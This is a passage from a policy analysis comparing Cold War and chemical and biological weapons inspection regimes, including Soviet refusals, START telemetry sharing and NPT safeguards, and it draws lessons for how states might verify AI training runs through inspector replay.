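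Mahley's statement is only indirect evidence of what pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies wanted. They certainly had valuable secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a new drug in the 1980s took an average of 12 years and about $194 million to develop. But some drug companies already let a British agency periodically inspect American plants that made certain sterile drugs for sale in the United Kingdom. The agency gave one or two months' notice and could not release information without the company's permission. The companies gained access to a market in return, whereas the protocol offered them no comparable benefit. This suggests that their attitude to foreign inspectors would depend on the terms of an inspection and what they got for it. It is also hard to tell how much companies' objections influenced the 2001 decision, because American negotiators had emphasised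 trade secrets in the chemical talks while worrying more about military ones.

The protocol's defenders thought it was worth having despite its flaws. Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, described the state of the talks at a House hearing two weeks before the announcement. At the same hearing, former ambassador James Leonard argued that completing the protocol would make the United States more secure. Supporters expected declarations, visits and investigations together to deter cheating by making governments less confident that they could hide it. This argument holds only if inspectors have some chance of noticing a violation. Mahley thought a visit to a guilty facility had almost none, in which case extra visits would deter very little.

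Other countries evidently disagreed with him. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the negotiations had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. But the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that some diplomats suspected some delegations of endorsing the text to score points before an expected American rejection. According to *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*, the United States proposed mostly old ideas for voluntary national measures at the convention's review conference later that year.

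### What explains the different decisions

The United States was ahead in both fields, so the size of its lead does not explain why it accepted one inspection system and rejected the other. A lead may explain why it was almost alone in holding back from the protocol in 2001. With so few countries holding back, the protocol's supporters almost certainly included some with large drug industries, but none had described a biodefence programme as extensive as the American one. Mahley also quotes a delegation that wanted to delete the protections for business information because they were "the concern of only a few advanced countries". The secrecy-cost formula predicts that a follower would take this position.

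It is less clear that a biological visit would have revealed more than a chemical one. The Luling trial showed that inspectors could learn valuable secrets from a chemical plant, and the United States joined the chemical weapons treaty anyway. Mahley's claim that biological secrets are harder to hide is plausible, but he gives no example in his statement of a visit that exposed one.

The chance of detecting a violation differed more clearly between chemical and biological inspections. Inspectors could repeatedly visit the few hundred American plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals, while nobody could compile a reliable list of biological facilities. Mahley overstates the contrast, because the chemical treaty also leaves thousands of lower-risk plants with almost no chance of a visit. Still, chemical inspectors could focus on the most dangerous materials and test for them.

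Fear of exposing defence secrets arose in both the chemical and the biological talks. In the chemical talks, negotiators could exclude some military sites from routine inspection and still have a useful treaty. Mahley believed that similar exclusions would make the biological protocol useless. The fear therefore seems to have been decisive only where inspections were also poor at detecting violations.

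In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) combine these considerations into a theory based on two properties of a technology, and examine arms control across 24 technologies. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and when it is low, inspectors need to look more closely. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and when it is high, a close look is more likely to reveal other secrets. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where inspections that could detect cheating would disclose too much.

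Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian chemistry but of limited use to armed forces, so states can tolerate intrusive inspections. They put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. This classification fits the American decisions, but it is debatable. Elsewhere in the article, they describe chemical and biological weapons in the same way, as tools of specialised military units, with related civilian technologies used throughout the economy. Based on that description, the theory would predict similar outcomes for both.

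Even so, their account explains the difference between the two treaties better than leadership does, mainly because it includes detection. It explains less well why the United States and its allies disagreed about the same protocol, because it treats a technology's properties as the same for every country. Two decisions by different administrations are too little evidence to determine how much each factor mattered, and the change of president in 2001 may also have mattered.

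### What each explanation predicts for replay

If the size of the lead matters, a leading AI developer should demand narrower inspections than a follower and more in return for them. The chemical industry's behaviour suggests that the leader may still accept inspections, especially if it can help write the procedures and its rivals are inspected too. But American chemical companies had stopped making the weapons that the treaty banned, while AI developers make their money from the models that an agreement might restrict. They may be more willing to let an inspector confirm that they tested a model for safety than to accept a limit on the size of the models they train.

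If the main issue is how much an inspection reveals, an open replay of a frontier training run should meet more resistance than a visit to a chemical plant. The engineer at Luling had to infer a process from pipes and paperwork, whereas an inspector conducting an open replay would have the working code and the weights, and shrouding them would stop the replay. Leading developers should be much more willing to accept a sealed facility that reported only whether the results matched, which would be more like a chemical test that detects only treaty-controlled substances.

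If acceptance of inspections depends on whether they can detect cheating, it should also depend on how many places could host a forbidden training run, since replay alone would miss a run done in secret. If frontier training requires a few very large data centres, inspectors could watch them much as they watch the most sensitive chemical plants. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then face a problem closer to Mahley's, and a leading developer would have less reason to risk its secrets.

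If defence secrets matter most, military and intelligence agencies will oppose inspections most strongly, even when companies are willing to take part. Governments would probably try to exempt their own training runs, as the United States tried to shield military sites from routine chemical inspections. A broad exemption would give a cheating state an obvious place to train a forbidden model, so rivals might reject an agreement with such an exemption.

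Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would need to examine the inner workings of AI systems to tell military from civilian uses, and states would fear that this could expose many other military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they develop, although a violation might then be discovered only after it had done damage. By this reasoning, states should refuse open replay.

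The prediction is weaker for a sealed replay. Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring technology constant in their theory, but a sealed facility would be a new kind of monitoring, designed to detect violations without disclosing the evidence. Harack and colleagues propose running such checks in a data centre that rival states would verify jointly. If both sides trusted it, a leader would have much less reason to refuse inspection.

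## Soviet resistance to on-site inspection

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons from 1945 until at least the late 1960s, yet the United States usually asked for inspectors and the Soviet Union usually refused them. The opposite would have happened if the leader always had more to lose from inspection.

One reason for Soviet resistance was that American society was more open. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that the United States thought it was at a disadvantage because its openness made it easier to watch than the Soviet Union, and that it therefore favoured inspections. Being behind also gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse, since inspectors might have found out how weak the Soviet Union was.

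### Three refusals

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and send inspectors into every country. No state could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

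The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls later. He also refused to give up the veto and objected that the authority would interfere in countries' internal affairs. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. It started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb in August 1949. Inspectors would have learned how far behind the project was, but they would also have ended it. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence about secrecy, because the Soviet Union would have had to reject the plan even if it had nothing embarrassing to hide.

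The Soviet response to Open Skies is better evidence. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other fly over its territory, so that neither would have to fear a surprise attack. The Soviet Union replied that the flights would be used for spying. Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei writes in American Heritage's *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* that his father had nothing against the idea itself, but feared the Americans would discover "how much weaker we were than they" and attack while they could. He adds that his father opposed later inspections for the same reason.

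Sergei Khrushchev puts the Soviet stockpile in 1956 at 426 nuclear warheads and the American advantage at 10.8 to 1, which would be about 4,600 American warheads. His father tried to make up for the gap by bluffing. Over lunch on a visit to England that April, he told his hosts how many warheads it would take to destroy their island.

Other evidence supports the son's recollection, though it came decades later and could be too kind to his father. In memoirs that Time excerpted, Khrushchev worries that an enemy could destroy his first long-range missiles before they took off, because planes or satellites could easily spot the launch pads. He made a similar argument privately in July 1961, when he told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that monitoring before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence". According to the Soviet record, UMD Digital Archive's *Continuation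 of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he feared that the Americans would see what the Soviet Union had and abandon disarmament. The translation is unclear about which side would turn out to have less than expected. Earlier in the conversation he had boasted that his country had enough nuclear weapons for a war, but by Emery-Xu and colleagues' count it had four long-range missiles that year.

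Khrushchev told McCloy that inspectors could go anywhere once disarmament was complete, but that until then the monitoring at each stage should cover only the weapons given up at that stage. A weak state could accept this more easily than broader inspection, because inspectors would not see the forces it still relied on.

The third dispute was over a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* recounts that experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to detect violations. The difficulty was underground explosions, which instruments could not always tell from earthquakes. In the talks that followed, the Soviet delegate wanted to ban tests immediately and discuss inspection afterwards, while the West wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Time's *Russia* reports that the West discovered during the talks that a country could hide a test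 from the instruments by exploding the bomb in a cave. When the two sides finally discussed the details of inspection, the West demanded 20 visits a year.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides came close to agreement. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States lowered its demand to seven, according to Brac (1984), in *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*. They could not agree on a number, so the treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

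The difference between three and seven inspections a year was significant for detection. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five are secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of catching at least one of the tests, and seven would have a 55% chance. Inspectors would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious tremors.

It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained by holding out for three inspections. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman quote its stated objection that compulsory inspections would gather information unrelated to testing and amount to espionage. They also cite a secret American paper from 1963, which concluded that the Soviet Union mainly feared revealing targets for an attack on its nuclear forces. It also objected to any outside authority operating on its territory. But it was willing to accept three inspections, and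 four more would probably not have revealed many more targets, especially as American satellites were already photographing the country.

Politics probably accounts for much of the deadlock. Brac says that factions opposed to compromise held back both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev also believed an American negotiator had told the Soviet side that two to four inspections would be enough, though the negotiator denied saying this. Accepting more would then have embarrassed Khrushchev, whatever the inspectors saw.

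### Offers that neither side expected to carry out

The record of offers and refusals may also be misleading, because both governments sometimes made proposals for political effect. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalls in Time's *Breaking with Moscow* that he once asked Gromyko how to explain a reversal of policy. Gromyko replied that no explanation was needed, since the main aim was political effect. Shevchenko describes Khrushchev's 1959 proposal for complete disarmament as a propaganda success that Western leaders recognised as a ploy.

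American offers could be insincere too. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. In 1964 it publicly offered to freeze both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. A senior American official said afterwards that mutual inspection of this kind was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Officials worried, for instance, that inspectors would learn how American warheads were designed.

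A leader can look more open than it is by proposing inspections that it expects the follower to refuse. The Soviet refusals show that a follower may guard its secrets closely, but not that the United States would have accepted the inspections it proposed.

### Coe and Vaynman's theory

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse arms inspections. Two states could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it.

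The model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. The first can admit inspectors or stay closed, which leaves the second to rely on spies and satellites. An agreement saves both the cost of arming or conflict, and the monitor can share its savings with the other state as a reward for not arming. The agreement has to meet two requirements.

The *transparency requirement* is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. In a slightly simplified notation, this means:

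δ[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δ*λG*

*k* is the cost of trying to arm in secret, *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and *G* is what a state would gain by succeeding rather than being caught. *S* is the largest reward the monitor can offer, *τ* is the chance that it detects a failed attempt, and *δ* is the weight the states give to the next period. The left side is the reward a state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

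With the illustrative values δ = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *G* = 4 and *S* = 0.53, the temptation is 0.26, and monitoring has to detect a failed attempt about half the time to outweigh it. If satellites can do this, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise, the state that could arm has to let inspectors in.

The *security requirement* limits how much the inspected state can safely open to inspectors. Inspectors may notice things that would help their government in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, the monitor will gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Continuing the example, suppose that everything in dispute is worth 10. In a conflict, the monitor would expect to get 4. The inspected state would expect to get 3, or 7 if it had managed to arm. No agreement can then last if inspections raise the monitor's expected share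 from 4 to more than about 6.7.

An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a level always exists if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, however tempting it is to cheat. So in their theory, the fear of cheating prevents an agreement only when the inspections needed to remove that fear are themselves dangerous.

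How dangerous inspections are depends largely on what else the inspectors can see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could check the first ban at a few large plants, but to check the second they might have to visit many military bases, where they would see much more.

The model does not depend on which state is ahead. A state has reason to refuse inspectors if they would find something that helps its rival, whether a technique to copy or a weakness to attack. Secrecy also has an innocent explanation in the model. Without an agreement, a state stays closed to avoid giving away an advantage in a conflict. It has no need to hide that it is arming, because the monitor already knows it will.

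### How well the theory fits the evidence

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. The office that hid the weapons programmes also organised his bodyguards, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

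The interwar case shows a stronger power hiding a weakness. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but they failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty in 1932 called "a dangerously low level". The Admiralty considered this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain wanted to hide the shortage from its friends as well as its enemies, because it had promised to defend France against Germany and inspectors would have shown that it could do little to keep that promise.

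Coe and Vaynman compare the failed freeze of 1964 with SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited missile launchers. By 1972, both sides had better satellites, so they no longer needed inspectors. They limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count launchers.

Other factors complicate this comparison. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 it had largely caught up, so it might have accepted a limit then even without better satellites. Iraq may also have had a reason to refuse inspections besides protecting the regime. Coe and Vaynman say it had no other reason, but they also report that it planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Permanent inspections would have prevented that.

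Other scholars emphasize domestic politics, especially hawks who considered any proposed inspections too weak. Coe and Vaynman answer that governments could have satisfied the hawks with stricter inspections if these had been safe. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, since almost any refusal can count as evidence that someone thought inspection unsafe. A better test is whether a state accepts inspectors where it has nothing to hide. The Soviet Union did so in 1959, when it agreed to inspections in Antarctica, far from its military secrets, so it was not opposed to inspectors on principle.

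Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That is the total spent on races where the trade-off arose, and nobody knows how much of it an agreement would have saved.

### Why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1987

The 1987 INF Treaty abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because they travelled on trucks, often at night. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. Four years later, the Soviet Union let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories, at Votkinsk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that 30 inspectors stayed there for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet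 inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement largely to safer inspection methods. The Votkinsk plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, and opening the canisters to tell them apart would have revealed too much about the SS-25. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured only the second stage, which was enough to identify a banned missile. The Soviets remained suspicious of the scanner and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

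The scanner helps explain the form of the treaty, but probably not why Soviet policy changed. During the second round of talks, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while his side would let them inside. If the offer was sincere, the Soviets did not need a scanner to make inspection acceptable. Coe and Vaynman think that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs, but they also found signs in an adviser's papers that the government was seriously considering inspections.

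Another explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies had changed their minds about what secrecy was protecting. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of Soviet troops in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had basically been "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman think he meant weaknesses that threatened some leaders' careers more than the country's security. Inspections could even help Gorbachev by giving him more control over the armed forces and the arms industry.

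This explanation accounts for the timing more convincingly, but it relies heavily on memoirs. Shevardnadze had won the argument and had good reason to make the old policy look foolish.

The Soviet position had also improved. In 1956, an American president who learned the true size of the Soviet stockpile might have thought he could destroy it. By 1986 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, and learning that some of its divisions were in poor shape would not have made an attack any safer. Coe and Vaynman cite no Soviet document that gives this as a reason, but it would explain why leaders could treat exposure as only an embarrassment. The treaty also benefited them by removing the American Pershing II missile, which could strike Soviet targets with very little warning.

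As an agreement became likely, American officials also began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, including stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. They nicknamed their own earlier demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. The United States eventually narrowed the inspections it demanded, and in the last weeks of the talks it was still trying to exclude some of its own sites.

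The leader thus did guard its secrets, much as the argument about replay predicts, but this became obvious only when the follower stopped refusing.

### Method secrets and position secrets

The United States, as the leader, was mostly protecting method secrets, while the Soviet Union, as the follower, was mostly protecting position secrets. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the CIA compared what each side would gain from mutual inspection. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research, where the Soviets still had much to learn. The United States would gain more from seeing general conditions in a closed country, such as the economy, troop training and equipment upkeep.

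The division between protecting technology and hiding weakness was never complete. Soviet officials also worried about revealing technical details of their missiles, and between the wars the United States feared that Japan would discover how poorly the Philippines were defended. Still, a follower is more likely than a leader to depend on hiding its weakness from a rival.

A method secret loses its value once everyone has the technique, but a secret about a weak position is worth keeping for as long as the weakness lasts, especially from a rival strong enough to exploit it. A leader can lose part of its lead by revealing its methods, while a follower that reveals its position may invite an attack, a trade restriction or tougher terms in a negotiation. A follower may therefore refuse an inspection even if it would learn a great deal from it.

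### What a follower's replay could expose

No source describes a developer refusing a replay in order to hide a weakness. The following examples are inferences from what a replay requires and from the Soviet case.

The follower may be hiding a shortage of chips. The settings and timings of a run would show roughly how many chips it used and how long they ran. If the follower had hinted that it had much more computing power, or claimed that it had trained its model very cheaply, a replay could show that this was false. A leader that learned how short of chips its rival was might decide to make fewer concessions.

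The records could also show that the follower had used chips that export controls bar it from buying. A government that discovered this could look for the supplier and tighten the controls. In Coe and Vaynman's model, sanctions are one of the costly actions a monitor can take, so inspections that made sanctions more effective would make the security requirement harder to meet. This might particularly concern Chinese developers, which cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips.

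Finally, the training data might include text generated by a rival's model, which an inspector from the rival's side would be well placed to recognise. The follower might then face a lawsuit, lose access to the model or have to admit that its progress depended on the rival's.

A position secret of this kind could reverse the result of the earlier example, in which the follower gained half a month from mutual replay. If the inspection had a 10% chance of exposing the follower's supply of banned chips, and losing that supply would set it back six months, the added expected loss would be 0.6 months. On average, the follower would then lose 0.1 months from the exchange and the leader would gain the same amount. These figures, like the original ones, are illustrative.

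The follower would have less to fear from inspection if its rival already knew what it would reveal. Analysts can often estimate how many chips a developer has from its purchases and data centres, just as satellites eventually revealed the size of the Soviet missile force. Evidence of smuggling or of copying from a particular model would be harder to get without inspection, so a follower might worry more about revealing that.

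A sealed facility that reported only whether the results matched would hide most of these facts, but perhaps not the type of chip. Different chips can produce slightly different numbers, so inspectors might want the facility to use the same type as the original run. A lagging developer that had trained on banned chips would then have to reveal this before the replay began, or accept a looser test on a different type.

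## Reciprocity in missile telemetry and nuclear safeguards

A leading and a lagging AI developer may both have secrets to protect, so they could agree that each will accept whatever inspection it asks of the other. Rival states usually insist on such reciprocity, but the same rule can burden one side more than the other. The United States and Russia argued about such a rule in 2009, when only Russia was developing new missiles. Governments had faced a related problem in the 1960s, when they had to decide whose nuclear plants international inspectors would visit.

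### What telemetry reveals

During a test flight, instruments on a long-range missile measure its acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times. The missile broadcasts these measurements, known as telemetry, and its engineers use them to assess its performance. A rival that records the broadcast can also learn from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that telemetry can reveal the missile's launch weight, its throw-weight (roughly, the load it can deliver), how long its fuel burned, and how many times it manoeuvred to release re-entry vehicles, which would contain the warheads in a war.

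A country testing a missile can keep the flight data secret by encrypting the telemetry that the missile broadcasts. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption that would impede verification, but it did not specify which data verification required. The testing country therefore decided for itself what to encrypt.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, left much less room for interpretation. During each flight test, a party had to "broadcast all telemetric information" from its measurements. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, each side also had to hand over recordings, the information needed to decode them, and a profile of the missile's acceleration within 50 days of a test. If it had made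 no relevant measurements, it had to supply a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

The exceptions were narrow. Apart from tests of retired missile types, a country could encrypt data on at most two tests a year, both of the same existing type. On those tests, it could encrypt only data about the front section after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. The United States also obtained an exception for its Minuteman II, which already stored re-entry data in a capsule and would have been expensive to redesign.

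START I needed its telemetry rules because it limited throw-weight and counted a set number of warheads for each type of missile. If a country declared six warheads for a missile but telemetry showed ten releases, the other side would have grounds to challenge the declaration. The data also helped each side judge the other's missiles, which the Congressional Research Service says may have prevented worst-case assessments.

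### Why Russia objected

Both sides had recently introduced new missiles when they signed START I. By the time the treaty expired in December 2009, Russia was developing new missiles such as the RS-24, while the United States was only rebuilding existing ones such as the Trident D-5, Collina reported in *START Stalls; Talks Continue*. Repeating START I's telemetry-sharing rule would have given the United States data on missiles it had never seen, while Russia would have received data mostly on missiles it had been studying for years.

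Russia considered this unequal because, according to Collina, the United States had no telemetry to report. That was an exaggeration, since the United States was using old Minuteman II missiles as targets in missile-defence tests, and START I required it to give Russia their telemetry, according to a press article translated by Watching America. Some American missile-defence officials wanted to encrypt that telemetry. So the rule also burdened the United States, though probably less than it burdened Russia.

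Russia also objected because the United States was testing interceptors designed to shoot down missiles, and START I did not require it to share data from the interceptors themselves. The Jamestown Foundation's *START Treaty Not Ready, While Afghan Cooperation is Stalled* reports Vladimir Putin's argument that free access to Russian test data could help the Americans perfect these defences.

In late December 2009, Putin suggested exchanging Russian data on offensive missiles for American data on missile defence. The State Department quickly rejected the idea, saying the new treaty was not the right place to deal with missile defence. The exchange might have been fairer than one limited to offensive missiles, because each side would have revealed the technology the other most wanted to understand. But it would also have required the Americans to expose a programme that the treaty did not limit.

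Russia stood to reveal more techniques unfamiliar to the other side in this exchange, even though the United States was ahead in missile defence. Its objection therefore fits the argument about replay, but it may also have been a bargaining tactic. For months, Russia had been asking for more information about American missile defences, and it could withhold telemetry as leverage.

### The New START compromise

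The Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear* reports that two senior American officials flew to Moscow in January 2010 to work through the remaining questions about verification, including telemetry. The presidents approved a deal in principle later that month and signed New START in April.

The State Department fact sheet *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) describes the compromise, under which each side would provide telemetry on the same number of launches, up to five a year. Early each year, a joint commission would agree on how many of the previous year's launches to include, and each country would choose which of its own launches to share telemetry from.

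The treaty text supports this account and gives the launching country even more control. Under New START's annex on telemetric information, a country that might share data from a launch must say so in its advance notification and leave that data unencrypted. For every other launch, it may use "any method of denying access". A country could therefore exclude its most sensitive tests before they took place. The annex also bars the exchange of data from re-entry vehicles.

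The annex requires both sides to hand over their recordings at the same time, so neither can take the other's data and then withhold its own. But the exchange cannot begin until the Bilateral Consultative Commission has agreed on how many launches to cover, which allows either side to keep the number low. The commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number at one launch by each country for 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports that the two sides agreed on one each again for 2012.

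START I applied the same rule to both countries, even though their secrets were not equally sensitive. New START reduced this difference by letting each country share telemetry from the launch it least minded disclosing. A country could satisfy the rule with an old missile whose performance its rival already understood. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that the agreement had reduced telemetry from a means of verification to a transparency measure, and that sharing data from only one launch a year would weaken even that.

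The American negotiators could accept so little because they did not need telemetry to verify New START, which did not limit throw-weight or restrict the development of new types of missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the defence secretary, Robert Gates, as saying, "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty." The PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), a Russian analysis, attributes the remaining exchanges to American domestic politics, because the Senate wanted to keep telemetry as a confidence-building measure. It adds that the exchanges were too few to help the United States improve its missile defences.

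Replay inspectors could not make the same compromise so easily, because the replayed segments are the evidence that a run took place as declared. One replay a year would miss most frauds, and a developer allowed to choose the segment would avoid the false ones, unless other safeguards prevented it.

A limited replay system for AI might expand as states got used to it, or shrink if one of them developed something new that it wanted to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) observes that all the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones, and recommends that states start with a limited system for AI and expand it later. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. But the two sides went from a full exchange of telemetry to exchanging it for one launch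 a year once they had less need of it and one of them had more to hide.

### How the exchange ended

Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. On 1 June, the State Department announced its response. Inside Defense reported that the response included no longer giving Russia U.S. telemetry. The treaty expired in February 2026.

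The break followed the war in Ukraine and affected all the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, so it is poor evidence that the telemetry terms were unfair. Still, equal terms can become less attractive to one side. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that if the military balance shifts after an agreement, the disadvantaged party may become interested in cheating or withdrawing, and the parties may need to adjust the balance to keep the agreement alive. An annual decision on how much to exchange, like New START's, allows some adjustment, but either country can use it to reduce the exchange to almost nothing.

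Reciprocity also lets each side respond to a violation by withholding its own data. This response is more effective the more the other side wants the data. In the replay example, the follower expects to gain six times as much from leaks as the leader does, so it would lose more if the leader stopped replays. The follower's threat to stop would matter mainly because the leader could no longer check for cheating.

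### The fear of industrial espionage in the 1960s

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, treats its members unequally. Five states may keep nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material from civil use. According to Baker, inspectors regularly measure the material at declared plants, verify the plants' layout and use surveillance to watch for diversion.

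During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries that they hoped would compete with those of the United States and Britain. They feared that inspectors would learn how their plants worked and that the information would reach foreign competitors. Those competitors would face no inspections themselves, because the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept any. Baker lists protecting commercial secrets and national industrial competitiveness among the pressures that shaped negotiations over nuclear verification.

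In December 1967, President Johnson tried to meet this objection. He announced that once the treaty's inspections began, the United States would open its own nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer within days. The formal agreements took effect in 1978 for Britain and 1980 for the United States.

The offers made commercial competition somewhat fairer. An American reactor company could now face the same inspectors as a German one, and the American government had more reason to want inspectors to protect trade secrets. The offers also made it harder to claim that the nuclear powers were imposing a burden they would not accept themselves.

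All five recognised nuclear powers now have voluntary agreements, but these did not make the burden equal. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) explains that they cover only plants that the state has offered and the IAEA has then selected. Military plants stay closed to inspectors. The IAEA also has little reason to spend its limited budget looking for diverted material in a country that is allowed to make bombs. If it selected one in ten eligible American plants, the average eligible plant would be exposed to a tenth as much inspection as a German plant that inspectors had to visit.

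The offers also did not reduce what a German company could lose. If inspectors leaked the design of its fuel plant, the damage would be the same whether or not they also visited an American plant. Equal inspection could compensate for that loss only by exposing the company's competitors to a similar risk.

Other changes were meant to keep inspections from leaking commercial secrets. The model inspection agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1971 required the agency to take every precaution to protect such secrets, limited routine inspections to certain strategic points within a plant, and let states object to particular inspectors. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Both relied on the United States for their defence and for much of their nuclear fuel, so it is hard to say how much the voluntary offers or the new protections persuaded them to ratify.

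A leading AI state could make a similar offer by opening its commercial training runs to the same inspectors that a follower has to admit. This might help answer complaints of unfairness, particularly if inspectors used the access. But if the leader exempted its military runs, inspections would show only that its companies were complying.

### Three meanings of equal replay

States that wanted reciprocal replay would have to decide what should be equal. They could replay the same number of segments from each side, replay the same share of each side's computing, or try to equalize the harm each side expects from losing secrecy.

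Extending the earlier example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's computing power, so its declared training consists of 1,000 segments and the follower's of 100, all the same size. As before, the leader has six secret techniques and the follower has one, each technique is worth half a month to a rival, and each segment has its own 20% chance of leaking all of its developer's techniques.

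If inspectors replay *n* segments, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The leader expects to lose (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 3 months, and the follower (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.5 months. The table also gives the chance that inspectors catch a violation of five falsified segments in each developer's records. All the figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Segments replayed (leader / follower) | Secrecy cost in months (leader / follower) | Leader's net loss in months | Chance of catching five false segments (leader / follower) |
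|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers: one each | 1 / 1 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% / 5% |
| Equal numbers: ten each | 10 / 10 | 2.7 / 0.4 | 2.2 | 5% / 42% |
| Equal shares: 1% of computing | 10 / 1 | 2.7 / 0.1 | 2.6 | 5% / 5% |
| Equal secrecy cost | 1 / 4, with the leader's chance of a leak halved | 0.3 / 0.3 | about 0 | 0.5% / 19% |

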